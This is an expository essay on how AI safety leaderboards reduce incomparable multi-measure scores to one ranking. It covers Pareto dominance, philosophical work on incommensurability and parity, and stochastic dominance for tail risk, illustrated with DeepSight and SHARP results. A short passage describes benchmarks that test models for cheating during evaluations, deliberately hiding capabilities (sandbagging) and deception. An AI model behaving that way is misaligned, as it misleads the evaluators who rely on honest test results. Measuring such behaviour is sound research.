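# How AI safety leaderboards turn incomparable models into a single ranking

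## What it means for two models to be incomparable

An AI safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how safely they behave on a fixed set of tests. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. One test might send each model a few hundred requests for help with fraud or weapons and count the refusals, and another might look for leaks of private data. The leaderboard's operator then turns the results into a single ranking. Software developers use these tables to choose a model to build on. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, calls that choice the first step in building an application and strongly recommends that developers consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when making it.

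Ranking models in a single order is easy with one test but already becomes a problem with two. Suppose four invented models are scored on two measures, where a measure is any single column of scores used to compare models and higher numbers are better. The first measure is the share of misuse attempts that a model resists. The second is the share of harmless requests that it answers, which drops when a model over-refuses (turns down harmless requests).

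| Model | Misuse attempts resisted (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 95 |
| C (the previous release of B) | 84 | 93 |
| D | 80 | 75 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here, B dominates C, and A, B and C all dominate D. Two models are incomparable when neither dominates the other and their scores are not identical. A and B are incomparable because A resists misuse better and B answers more harmless requests. A and C are also incomparable. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates, here A and B.

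Incomparable pairs are common when doing better on one measure tends to mean doing worse on another. That is the case here, since a model that refused everything would score 100 on misuse and 0 on harmless requests. A single measure can also produce incomparable pairs if there are several data sets. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, give a small example with three classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), four data sets, and scores for accuracy and training time. One classifier loses to another on every data set and drops out. The remaining two have equal training times on every data set, but each is more accurate on two of the four, so both stay on the Pareto front.

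A leaderboard presents a total order, in which any two models are either tied or ranked one above the other. Dominance gives only a partial order. If B dominates C and C dominates D, then B dominates D, but some pairs may be left unranked. A partial order is usually drawn as a Hasse diagram, in which each model is a dot placed above the models it dominates, and a line joins two dots when one dominates the other with no third model in between. In the diagram for these four models, D is at the bottom, with one line going up to A and another going up to C and then to B. No line joins D directly to B, since the path through C already shows that relation. No upward path connects A with B or C, so A is unranked against both, and its height on the page relative to theirs has no meaning.

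Three strict rankings are consistent with every line in that diagram: A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and B, C, A, D. The scores therefore allow model A to come first, second or third, but not last. To obtain one ranking, an operator must add something to the scores or discard part of them.

### Four situations that look alike in a table

When two models share a rank or sit in neighbouring rows, a reader cannot tell which of several quite different things has happened.

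Two models may be truly tied, with the same performance on every measure, in which case swapping one for the other would make no difference on those measures. Or they may differ by too little for the test to detect. If one resists 425 of 500 misuse attempts and the other resists 427, a fresh set of prompts could easily reverse their order. Or data may be missing because nobody ran the over-refusal test on one of them. The conflict between A and B is a different problem. Even if their scores were exact and complete, A would still be ten points ahead on one measure and fifteen behind on the other, so running the same tests again with more prompts would not resolve it.

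The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, makes a related distinction between "tentative" and "assertive" incompleteness. More information or further thought might close a tentative gap in a ranking, whereas an assertive gap is itself a conclusion, reached after the reasoning has gone as far as it can. Missing data and tiny differences cause tentative gaps. A conflict between measures may leave an assertive gap, but not if someone has a good reason to hold, for example, that ten points of misuse resistance outweigh fifteen points of helpfulness, because that reason would rank the pair. Sen also warns against blaming the gap on different units, since a person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them even though no common unit measures the two fruits.

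### The small-improvement test

Saying that neither A nor C is better overall could mean that they are equally good or that they can't be ranked. Philosophers of value distinguish these possibilities by considering a slight improvement to one model. If A and C are exactly equal, anything better than A is also better than C, so a slightly improved A would be better than C. If it isn't, A and C are not equal.

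According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), versions of the argument about preferences go back to the 1950s. Its best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal one does not seem to make it better than the musical one. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, compares a corporate lawyer with a philosopher in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

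Three of the four models show how incomparability differs from a tie. B is slightly better than C on both measures, so if A and C were tied, B would have to be better than A. But B and A are incomparable, just as C and A are. Nor can A be tied with both B and C, because then B and C would also be tied with each other. An operator who gives A and C a shared rank has therefore gone beyond the dominance relations, and must now place B above A as well.

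The obvious objection to the test in its philosophical form is that one career may really be better, or the two may really be equal, and people just can't tell. Chang replies with a case where such ignorance is unlikely, because it is hard to overrule people about how drinks taste to them. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. This reply works less well for AI models, because nobody has that kind of authority about how safe a model is.

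Chang's more abstract version does not rely on any one judgement. It starts with two very different things, X and Y, and adds or subtracts dollars from X to create a series of versions that runs from clearly worse than Y to clearly better. If a one-dollar difference can never turn a worse version into a better one, some version in between must be neither better nor worse than Y. That version cannot be equal to Y either, because adding fifty cents would then make it better and subtracting fifty cents would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would be enough after all. Chang concedes that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald, but argues separately that the resemblance is misleading.

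### How Raz, Chang and Broome read the result

Raz accepted the result and concluded that the options cannot be compared. In a passage from his 1986 book, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*, he calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not of equal value. The mark of incommensurability is that one option can be improved without becoming better than the other. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, describes this as a case where "better", "worse" and "equally good" are each determinately false of the pair.

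Chang accepts that two things can fail to be better, worse or equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They would be incomparable only if those three relations were the only ways two things can compare, an assumption Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. To argue against it, Chang supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo are both highly creative, but that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. A fourth relation must therefore hold between Mozart and Michelangelo,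 which Chang calls being "on a par".

The premise about small changes is plausible for overall value but false for dominance. If D's score on harmless requests rises one point at a time, A still dominates D when D is at 80 and 80, but the two are incomparable when D reaches 80 and 81. Few people would hesitate between A, at 95 and 80, and D at 80 and 81. Incomparability between rows of scores is thus a much weaker finding than incommensurability in Raz's sense. It means that the scores alone do not determine the order, and some incomparable pairs are easy to rank once someone says roughly how much each measure matters.

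John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, holds that incomparability is entirely a matter of vagueness. He uses the example of "redder than", comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, bluish purple definitely is not, and some colours in between are borderline. Broome treats a vague term as a set of "sharpenings", or precise ways of drawing the line, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. When the sharpenings disagree about a pair, the pair is "softly" incommensurate, which is plain vagueness. Raz's view requires "hard" incommensurateness, where the pair is definitely not ranked and definitely not equal, and Broome argues that betterness has none.

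His earlier argument for this was a "collapsing principle": if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B fails to be better than A, then B is definitely better. Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions. For example, the philosopher Luke Elson likes any large country better as a holiday destination than any country that is not large, and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle would make France definitely better than Ireland, which would require France to be definitely large, but it is only borderline.

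Broome's main case now rests on a puzzle about repeated choices, which can be put in terms of models. A developer who uses B switches to A, which seems allowed because neither is better. Later the developer switches from A to C, which seems allowed for the same reason. The developer now has C but could have kept B, which dominates it. If the incommensurateness is hard, Broome finds it difficult to say that either switch was a mistake. If it is vagueness, he can explain what went wrong. Each sharpening of "safer overall" can be treated as a weight, the share that misuse resistance gets in an average of the two measures, with the rest going to harmless requests. For any weight below 0.6, B beats A and the first switch was wrong. For any weight above about 0.54, A beats C and the second switch was wrong. Every weight falls in at least one of those ranges, so the developer definitely made a mistake,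 although there may be no definite answer as to which switch it was. Vagueness also allows the gradation that Broome thinks hard incommensurateness lacks, since B beats A on more of the sharpenings than C does.

The dispute remains open, but it matters less to a reader of leaderboards, because neither Raz, Chang nor Broome would accept "A is safer than B" as true for a pair that really is a hard case. Raz and Chang would call it false, and Broome would call it neither true nor false.

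### Best and maximal

Sen argues that people can choose without a full ranking. He separates two ideas that are both commonly called "the best option". An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be best when some pairs are unranked. Among the four models, A and B are both maximal and none is best, though B would be best if A were removed. A developer with only these scores has a reason to reject C and D but no reason, so far, to prefer A to B or B to A. Sen warns with the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, even though either would have been good enough.

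In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) worries that if two alternatives truly cannot be compared, no choice between them can be justified. Part of the appeal of parity is that it allows such choices to be justified. Sen requires only that no available alternative is better than the one chosen.

Dominance is worded with "at least as good" rather than "not worse" because the two phrases can differ in meaning. They mean the same with ordinary numerical scores, but differ when some grades on a single measure are unranked against each other. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that a dominance principle worded with "not worse" then leads to cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Three measures are enough to produce a cycle if each awards the grades "high", "low" or "other", with "high" above "low" and "other" unranked against both. Suppose X receives high, other, low;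 Y receives low, high, other; and Z receives other, low, high. X is better than Y on the first measure and not worse on the other two, so the "not worse" principle puts X above Y. By the same reasoning, it puts Y above Z because of the second measure, and Z above X because of the third. With the "at least as good" wording, no model dominates another, so there is no cycle.

A column of ranks cannot show that two models are incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) points out that assigning one number to each item therefore cannot represent incommensurable items, even if the numbers indicate only order. Jansen and colleagues regard the two common responses as extremes. Analysts can stop at the Pareto front, which is cautious but ignores how large the differences are, or they can combine all the scores into a weighted sum,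 which ranks every model but depends heavily on the weights.

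## Comparing models on every measure at once

Dominance ranked four of the six pairs among the invented models A to D, but it ranks far fewer on a real leaderboard with nine measures. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 14 language models on "frontier" risks, meaning severe harms that the most capable general-purpose models could make possible. Each score is a safety rate from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the nine.

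The project's code repository, AI45Lab's *DeepSafe*, dates the leaderboard to 6 February 2026 and has a one-line description of each test. EvalFaking tests for cheating during an evaluation, Sandbagging for deliberate hiding of capabilities, and Manipulation for resistance to manipulation in conversation. MASK, DeceptionBench and BeHonest concern deception or honesty. RUP tests reasoning under pressure, AIRD covers risks in uncontrolled scenarios, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry. Seven of the 14 models are enough to follow most of the argument.

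| Measure | Kimi-K2-Thinking | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-3-27B-IT | InternLM3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalFaking | 98.08 | 96.17 | 99.68 | 90.42 | 88.18 | 96.49 | 85.94 |
| Sandbagging | 69.25 | 79.58 | 63.17 | 79.67 | 76.17 | 57.33 | 71.75 |
| Manipulation | 1.11 | 33.33 | 32.22 | 32.22 | 30.00 | 28.89 | 11.11 |
| MASK | 63.91 | 42.68 | 46.18 | 39.95 | 40.75 | 39.26 | 45.02 |
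| DeceptionBench | 96.67 | 75.56 | 75.56 | 71.67 | 65.56 | 70.00 | 58.89 |
| BeHonest | 69.25 | 71.71 | 61.80 | 55.04 | 47.62 | 61.61 | 68.05 |
| RUP | 87.50 | 96.88 | 93.75 | 96.88 | 96.88 | 90.63 | 56.25 |
| AIRD | 95.33 | 100.00 | 98.00 | 98.67 | 94.00 | 94.00 | 100.00 |
| WMDP | 93.23 | 66.89 | 61.35 | 61.12 | 60.78 | 56.75 | 61.76 |
| Mean | 74.93 | 73.64 | 70.19 | 69.51 | 66.66 | 66.11 | 62.09 |
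| Rank by mean (of 14) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The other seven are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-30B and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. Developers have since released newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so the table is more useful as an example than as a guide to choosing a model.

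Kimi ranks first with a mean of 74.93, but it ties with Doubao for the lowest Manipulation score, 1.11. DeepSeek-R1 has the best score on Sandbagging and the worst on both AIRD and WMDP. GLM is last overall but ties for first on AIRD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety advantage on one measure does not carry over to others, and they report that no model leads on more than two. That is true only if ties are excluded, because GPT-4o is first or tied for first on four. The printed ranking also mistakenly places Claude Sonnet 4.5 (70.86) above Qwen2.5-72B (71.26).

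### Two comparable pairs out of 91

Fourteen models form 91 pairs. The counts below come from comparing each pair on all nine measures in the published table.

Only two pairs are comparable. GPT-4o dominates Gemma, with a better score on eight measures and a tie on RUP, and Llama beats InternLM on all nine. The other 89 pairs are incomparable, which leaves 12 of the 14 models on the Pareto front.

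GLM is one of the twelve, despite ranking last. To dominate it, a model would need to score 100 on AIRD, and only GPT-4o and Doubao do. GPT-4o is ahead of GLM on seven measures, by more than 40 points on RUP, but 2.34 points behind on MASK. Doubao is behind GLM on Sandbagging and other measures. One good score is often enough to keep a model on the front. A model that is alone in first place on any measure cannot be dominated, however badly it does on the rest.

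At the top of the ranking, Kimi scores higher than GPT-4o on four measures and lower on five. Kimi's mean is 1.3 points higher because it leads by 21 to 26 points on MASK, DeceptionBench and WMDP, while it trails by 32 points on Manipulation and by less on the other four. The mean can rank this pair only because it counts a point on every measure equally.

### How many rankings fit the table

A linear extension is a full ranking that respects every relation in a partial order. The four invented models had three linear extensions. In *Optimizing Linear Extensions*, Tenner (2009) describes the number of linear extensions as a hint of how much information a partial order is missing.

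Counting linear extensions is "#P-complete", which means it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Even the improved algorithm in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (2026) takes time that grows about 1.79-fold with each added item. The DeepSight table is an easy case because its two dominance relations involve four different models. There are 14! ways to order 14 models, or about 87.2 billion. GPT-4o is above Gemma in exactly half of them, and Llama is above InternLM in exactly half of those. That leaves 14!/4, or about 21.8 billion, full rankings that agree with both dominance relations.

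The same count can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Singling out one of the 14! possible rankings takes 36.3 bits. The two dominance relations supply 2 of these, and the published order adds the other 34 or so. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) relates the number of linear extensions to the number of pairwise comparisons that someone would need, in the worst case, to recover a hidden full ranking. Here they would need at least 35 comparisons.

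Ten of the 14 models, including Kimi and GLM, neither dominate nor are dominated by any other model, so dominance gives no information about their rank. In a ranking drawn at random from the 21.8 billion, Kimi and GLM would each have a 1-in-14 chance of coming first, and GLM would rank above Kimi half the time.

Someone with good reasons to value a point on each of the nine measures equally would have grounds for the published order, so the extra 34 bits need not be arbitrary.

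### Why incomparability is nearly automatic

Two comparable pairs out of 91 looks like a striking result about AI safety. Most of it follows from the number of measures.

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give the basic calculation. It assumes that ties never occur and that the measures are independent, so a model's result on one doesn't help predict its results on the others. If two models are picked at random, the first has a probability of 1/2 of being ahead on any given measure and (1/2)^d of being ahead on all d of them. The second has the same chance, so the probability that the two are comparable, meaning that one is ahead on every measure, is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

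With two independent measures, one model would beat the other on both in half of all pairs. With five measures, one model would beat the other on all of them in one pair in 16, and with nine, in one pair in 256. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so nine independent measures would produce 0.36 comparable pairs on average. If the pairs are treated as independent of one another, a table of 14 rows of random numbers would have no comparable pair about 70% of the time and two or more about 5% of the time. The DeepSight table therefore has slightly more dominance than random numbers would usually give. A front of 12 models out of 14 is not by itself evidence that safety goals conflict.

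In other settings, the share of candidates on the Pareto front also grows as objectives are added. Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial problems with 1,024 candidate solutions, each a string of ten binary digits. Under 5% of the candidates were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

The number of measures it takes before no model is dominated depends on the number of models. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved that, as the number of randomly scattered points with independent coordinates grows, a sharp change occurs when the number of dimensions is about twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of points. Well below that threshold many points are dominated, and well above it almost certainly none are. The theorem describes a limit, so it is only a guide for small tables. For 14 models the threshold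 is about 7.6, and DeepSight has nine measures. The threshold is about 20 for a leaderboard with 1,000 models and exactly 20 for 1,024 points, which fits the artificial problems well.

### When measures move together

Real safety measures are not independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that comparable pairs of models are more common when the measures are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated.

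Correlation between measures can greatly increase the number of comparable pairs. If scores on nine measures followed normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 between every two measures, one pair of models in five would be comparable, or about 18 of the 91. If safety were mostly a single quality that all nine measures tracked, a table like DeepSight's should have shown far more than two comparable pairs. The low count is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong common quality behind the measures, but only weak evidence that the measures conflict.

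In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the differences between models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

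Some of the eight benchmarks nearly duplicate each other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a table with both has fewer independent columns than it appears to. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A table with HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard will therefore contain more incomparable pairs of models than the formula predicts. DeepSight's nine measures include no test of over-refusal, which Zhang and colleagues analyse separately, so that conflict cannot explain their result.

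*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. The paper does not infer a common safety factor.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a second leaderboard, published scores for its top 20 models on a different set of nine measures, which does include over-refusal, along with privacy, jailbreak resistance and the security of generated code. That table also has two comparable pairs, out of 190. In each, a larger version of Qwen3.5, with 122 billion or 9 billion parameters, dominates the 4-billion version. Nineteen of the 20 models are on the front.

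Across the full set of aiXamine results, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between two kinds of robustness to altered inputs, and −0.39 between jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests. Privacy had little relation to most other measures.

But the models in a top-20 table are incomparable partly because the table includes only the best models. A dominated model always has a lower mean than the model that dominates it, so cutting a list off by mean score tends to remove dominated models first. Dominance is easy to find in the extended aiXamine table, which includes weaker models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on all nine measures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is not in the top 20.

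### The objection that the front is too large

A developer who asks which model to use learns little from a list of twelve. Optimisation researchers have the same complaint about dominance. When nearly every candidate is on the Pareto front, being on it does little to distinguish a candidate or to guide the search for better ones.

The front can be defended as a report of what follows from the scores alone, not a way to pick a winner. This defence works well for Kimi and GPT-4o, where each model has leads of more than 20 points, but it is much less convincing for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o is ahead on seven measures, by almost 17 points on BeHonest, and level on RUP. It fails to dominate Mistral-Small only because it scores 79.58 on Sandbagging and Mistral-Small scores 79.67. Allowing for rounding, all the Sandbagging scores in the table are multiples of 1/1,200, so the 0.09-point gap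 would correspond to one answer in 1,200.

Five more models avoid being dominated by GPT-4o in the same way, each because it is ahead on just one measure. The margins are 0.32 points for InternLM, 1.27 for Qwen3-30B, 1.59 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2.34 for GLM and 2.59 for Doubao. Ignoring all six margins would make GPT-4o dominate seven models instead of one and would shrink the front from twelve models to seven. Whether it is reasonable to ignore them depends on how large the error in each test is.

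The two dominance relations are also fragile. The RUP scores are all multiples of 1/32, and five models share the top score of 96.88. A longer test might well separate GPT-4o from Gemma, and if Gemma scored higher by any margin, GPT-4o would no longer dominate it. Llama's narrowest lead over InternLM is 0.19 points, on BeHonest.

Under strict dominance, a difference of 0.09 points can block a comparison just as a difference of 40 points can. This is the more serious part of the objection because it applies even to short fronts. Several methods can shrink a front without a full set of weights, but each adds back some information about the size or importance of differences.

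### Choosing the measures

The quickest way to shrink the Pareto front is to use fewer measures. Two incomparable models stay incomparable whatever measures an operator adds. As a result, an option on the front stays there when someone adds an objective, and others may join it, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out. New measures can separate two models whose scores were identical, but otherwise they can only stop one model from dominating another.

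*Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) includes a proof that adding an objective leaves the Pareto front unchanged if the new objective is calculated from the existing ones and never falls when they rise. DeepSight's overall score meets both conditions because it is the mean of the other nine measures, so adding it as a tenth would not change how any pair of models compares.

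Most added measures do have an effect, and the DeepSight scores show how quickly these effects accumulate. The first row below uses only the three measures of deception and honesty.

| Measures used | Comparable pairs (of 91) | Expected if measures were independent | Models on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, DeceptionBench, BeHonest | 38 | 22.8 | 4 |
| The same three and Manipulation | 15 | 11.4 | 7 |
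| All nine | 2 | 0.4 | 12 |

On the three honesty measures alone, the front consists of Kimi, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could reject the other ten models without choosing any weights. Adding Manipulation makes 23 of the 38 comparable pairs incomparable, including all eight in which Kimi was the better model and all three in which DeepSeek-R1 was. Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zhang and colleagues found that such models averaged 11.6 on Manipulation, compared with about 30 for the others.

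Choosing either the short or the long list of measures requires a judgment about what should count. If operators leave Manipulation out, they decide that a score of 1.11 on it should not stop Kimi from dominating any rival, and if they include it, they decide that any lead over Kimi on that measure, however small, should. Dominance requires no weights among the measures in the table, but leaving a measure out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

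The same laboratory chose different measures in the same month. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed five dimensions of frontier risk, including cyber offence and self-replication, neither of which has a column in the DeepSight table. There are many benchmarks to choose from, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on a review of 210 of them.

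Leaderboard operators who agree on what to measure must still choose a test for each measure, and that choice can determine which models are comparable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean that some of them are poor tests, or that their designers had different but reasonable ideas of the concept. Desai and colleagues suspect that the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is a poor test. It ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

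## Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

Every score in the DeepSight table is an average of a model's results on one test, and an average can hide how bad the worst responses are. Suppose testers give the same 1,000 prompts to two new hypothetical models, again called A and B. They grade each failure for severity from 1 to 10 and give harmless responses a 0. A has 90 failures of severity 1, and B has nine of severity 10. Both models have a mean severity of 0.09, so a leaderboard that ranked by the mean would show a tie.

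Few operators would be indifferent between A and B. An operator who has to investigate every failure by hand, with the same effort per case, would prefer B because it fails a tenth as often, but one whose users could be injured by a single severity-10 response would prefer A. Stochastic dominance is a family of rules for identifying the comparisons on which such people must agree. For a stated class of evaluators, one model dominates another if every evaluator in the class finds its distribution of outcomes at least as good.

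### First-order and second-order dominance

Both rules start by lining up each model's responses from worst to best. Let Q_A(p) be the severity of A's response at position p in the line, where p runs from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the best. A dominates B at first order if

Q_A(p) ≤ Q_B(p) for every p,

with A strictly better somewhere. (Textbooks usually state the rule for quantities where more is better, which turns the inequality round.) The class of evaluators here is everyone who prefers lower severity to higher, however they weigh the steps between. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (2026) traces the rule to a 1955 paper by Lehmann and notes that the means, medians and all other percentiles of the two distributions must then fall in the same order.

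In the worked case, A is better at the nine worst positions, where its severity is 1 and B's is 10. B is better at the next 81, where its severity is 0 and A's is 1. The models tie at the remaining 910. Neither model dominates at first order, because each is better than the other at some positions.

Second-order dominance compares running totals instead of single positions. A dominates B at second order if

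∫₀ᵖ Q_A(s) ds ≤ ∫₀ᵖ Q_B(s) ds for every p,

again with a strict inequality somewhere. In other words, however many of the worst responses someone adds up, A's total severity is no higher than B's.

| Worst responses counted | Total severity, A | Total severity, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All 1,000 | 90 | 90 |

A's total is never higher, so A dominates B. This time the class of evaluators is smaller and contains only risk-averse ones, for whom each further point of severity adds at least as much harm as the point before. Someone who squares severity gets a total harm of 90 for A and 900 for B. Someone who counts every point equally is indifferent, and everyone else in the class strictly prefers A. The operator who pays a fixed cost per failure is outside the class, because the first point of severity incurs the whole cost and the other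 nine add nothing. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) says the second-order rule is popular because it fits risk-averse preferences.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so the second-order rule ranks at least as many pairs. It still leaves some pairs unranked. The last row of the table is the mean multiplied by 1,000, so a model with a worse mean cannot dominate at second order, however much better its worst responses are.

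Dividing a running total by the number of responses counted gives a common measure of tail risk, called conditional value at risk or tail value at risk. Over the worst 1% of responses, the average severity is 1 for A and 9 for B. Over the worst 5%, it is 1 for A and 1.8 for B, and from 9% onwards the two are equal. A leaderboard that published only one of these averages would have to choose a cut-off, and that choice would determine how large the difference looked. Second-order dominance requires one model to do at least as well as the other at every cut-off. Another shortcut, the mean adjusted by the standard deviation, can contradict second-order dominance, according to a table of risk measures in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024).

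### Means and tails in safety data

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) measured tail risk for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable information. The paper converted each harm score h, between 0 and 1, to −log(1 − h), which grows steeply as h approaches 1. It then added the four results to get one risk number per response. Its main statistic is the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

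Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean risk of 0.463 and a tail risk of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.449 and 3.78. Claude was better on average and Gemini was better in the tail, so on these figures neither dominates the other at second order. The mean and the tail give the same order for the other 54 of the 55 pairs. Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages conceal tail risk, and they report in their abstract more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar means. Their table of model results contains no such pair and supports only the weaker conclusion that the tail can matter when two models are close. Agreement between the mean and the tail does not establish dominance for the other 54 pairs, since that would require a check at every cut-off.

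Researchers have also used dominance in safety training. Developers often train a model to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness score of its outputs below a limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced that limit with a constraint on the whole distribution of scores, relative to that of a reference model. They reported that their models' responses were less harmful than those from standard methods and competitive in helpfulness. In their tests, the advantage also held on HarmBench, which was not part of the training data.

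First-order dominance leaves many distributions unranked, so the method uses a score instead. It adds up the gaps at every position where the new model is better than the reference and requires the sum to reach a threshold. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high sum does not certify dominance. In the worked case, with A as the reference, B would earn 0.081 for being one point better at 81 of 1,000 positions and lose nothing for being nine points worse at nine others. With B as the reference, A would also earn 0.081. They also offer a version that gives the worst positions more weight, which would distinguish A from B. The weights express how much risk the developer will accept.

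A comparison of distributions can't include failures that the test never triggered. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would be missing from about 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such small probabilities in stages. The method keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, searches near them for others at least as extreme, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability, so three stages that each keep a tenth reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough in some cases. However, the paper measures overlong and repetitive output, not harmful advice, and its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so a tail probability describes a model only in combination with a particular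 source of prompts.

### Measures that only rank

The second-order result for A relied on severity 10 being exactly ten times as bad as severity 1. Many safety labels have no such scale. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses human labels of Safe, Low, Medium and High. Medium is worse than Low, but the labels don't specify by how much, so an analyst who codes High as 3 may get a different second-order result from one who codes it as 30. First-order dominance depends only on the order of the labels, so it doesn't change under any recoding that keeps that order. The tail averages in SHARP are open to the same objection. Abhishek and colleagues say the order of their risk numbers is meaningful, but an average over the worst 5% also depends on the distances between the numbers.

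Leaderboards may well mix measures whose differences are meaningful with measures that only rank models. Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD), which Jansen and colleagues used to compare classifiers, can handle both at once. It starts from each model's scores on each data set, for example an accuracy of 0.85 and a training time of "fast". The analyst declares which kind each measure is.

That declaration allows two kinds of comparison. One row is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every measure. One improvement is at least as large as another if it gains at least as much on each measure with meaningful differences and, on each rank-only measure, starts no higher and ends no lower than the other. For example, going from 0.80 and slow to 0.90 and fast is at least as large an improvement as going from 0.80 and medium to 0.85 and medium. These rules leave many pairs of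 improvements unranked.

The next step is to collect every utility function that respects all of these statements. A utility function gives each row of scores a single number. In this collection, better rows get higher numbers and larger improvements get larger increases. Some of the functions depend almost entirely on accuracy and others mostly on speed, so nobody has to pick weights. If E is the average over data sets, model A dominates model B when

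E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every utility function u in the collection.

The GSD-front is the set of models that no other model strictly dominates in this sense.

The result depends a good deal on whether the analyst initially declares each measure to be rank-only or to have meaningful differences. With a single rank-only measure, the collection of utility functions contains every increasing function, and GSD is the same as first-order dominance. If all the measures have meaningful differences and the scores cover their scales finely, equal steps on a measure must have equal value, so each utility function is a weighted sum with positive weights. GSD then ranks a pair only if one model's average is at least as good on every measure, which is the Pareto comparison on mean scores. If an analyst treated all nine DeepSight measures this way, the front would still have 12 models.

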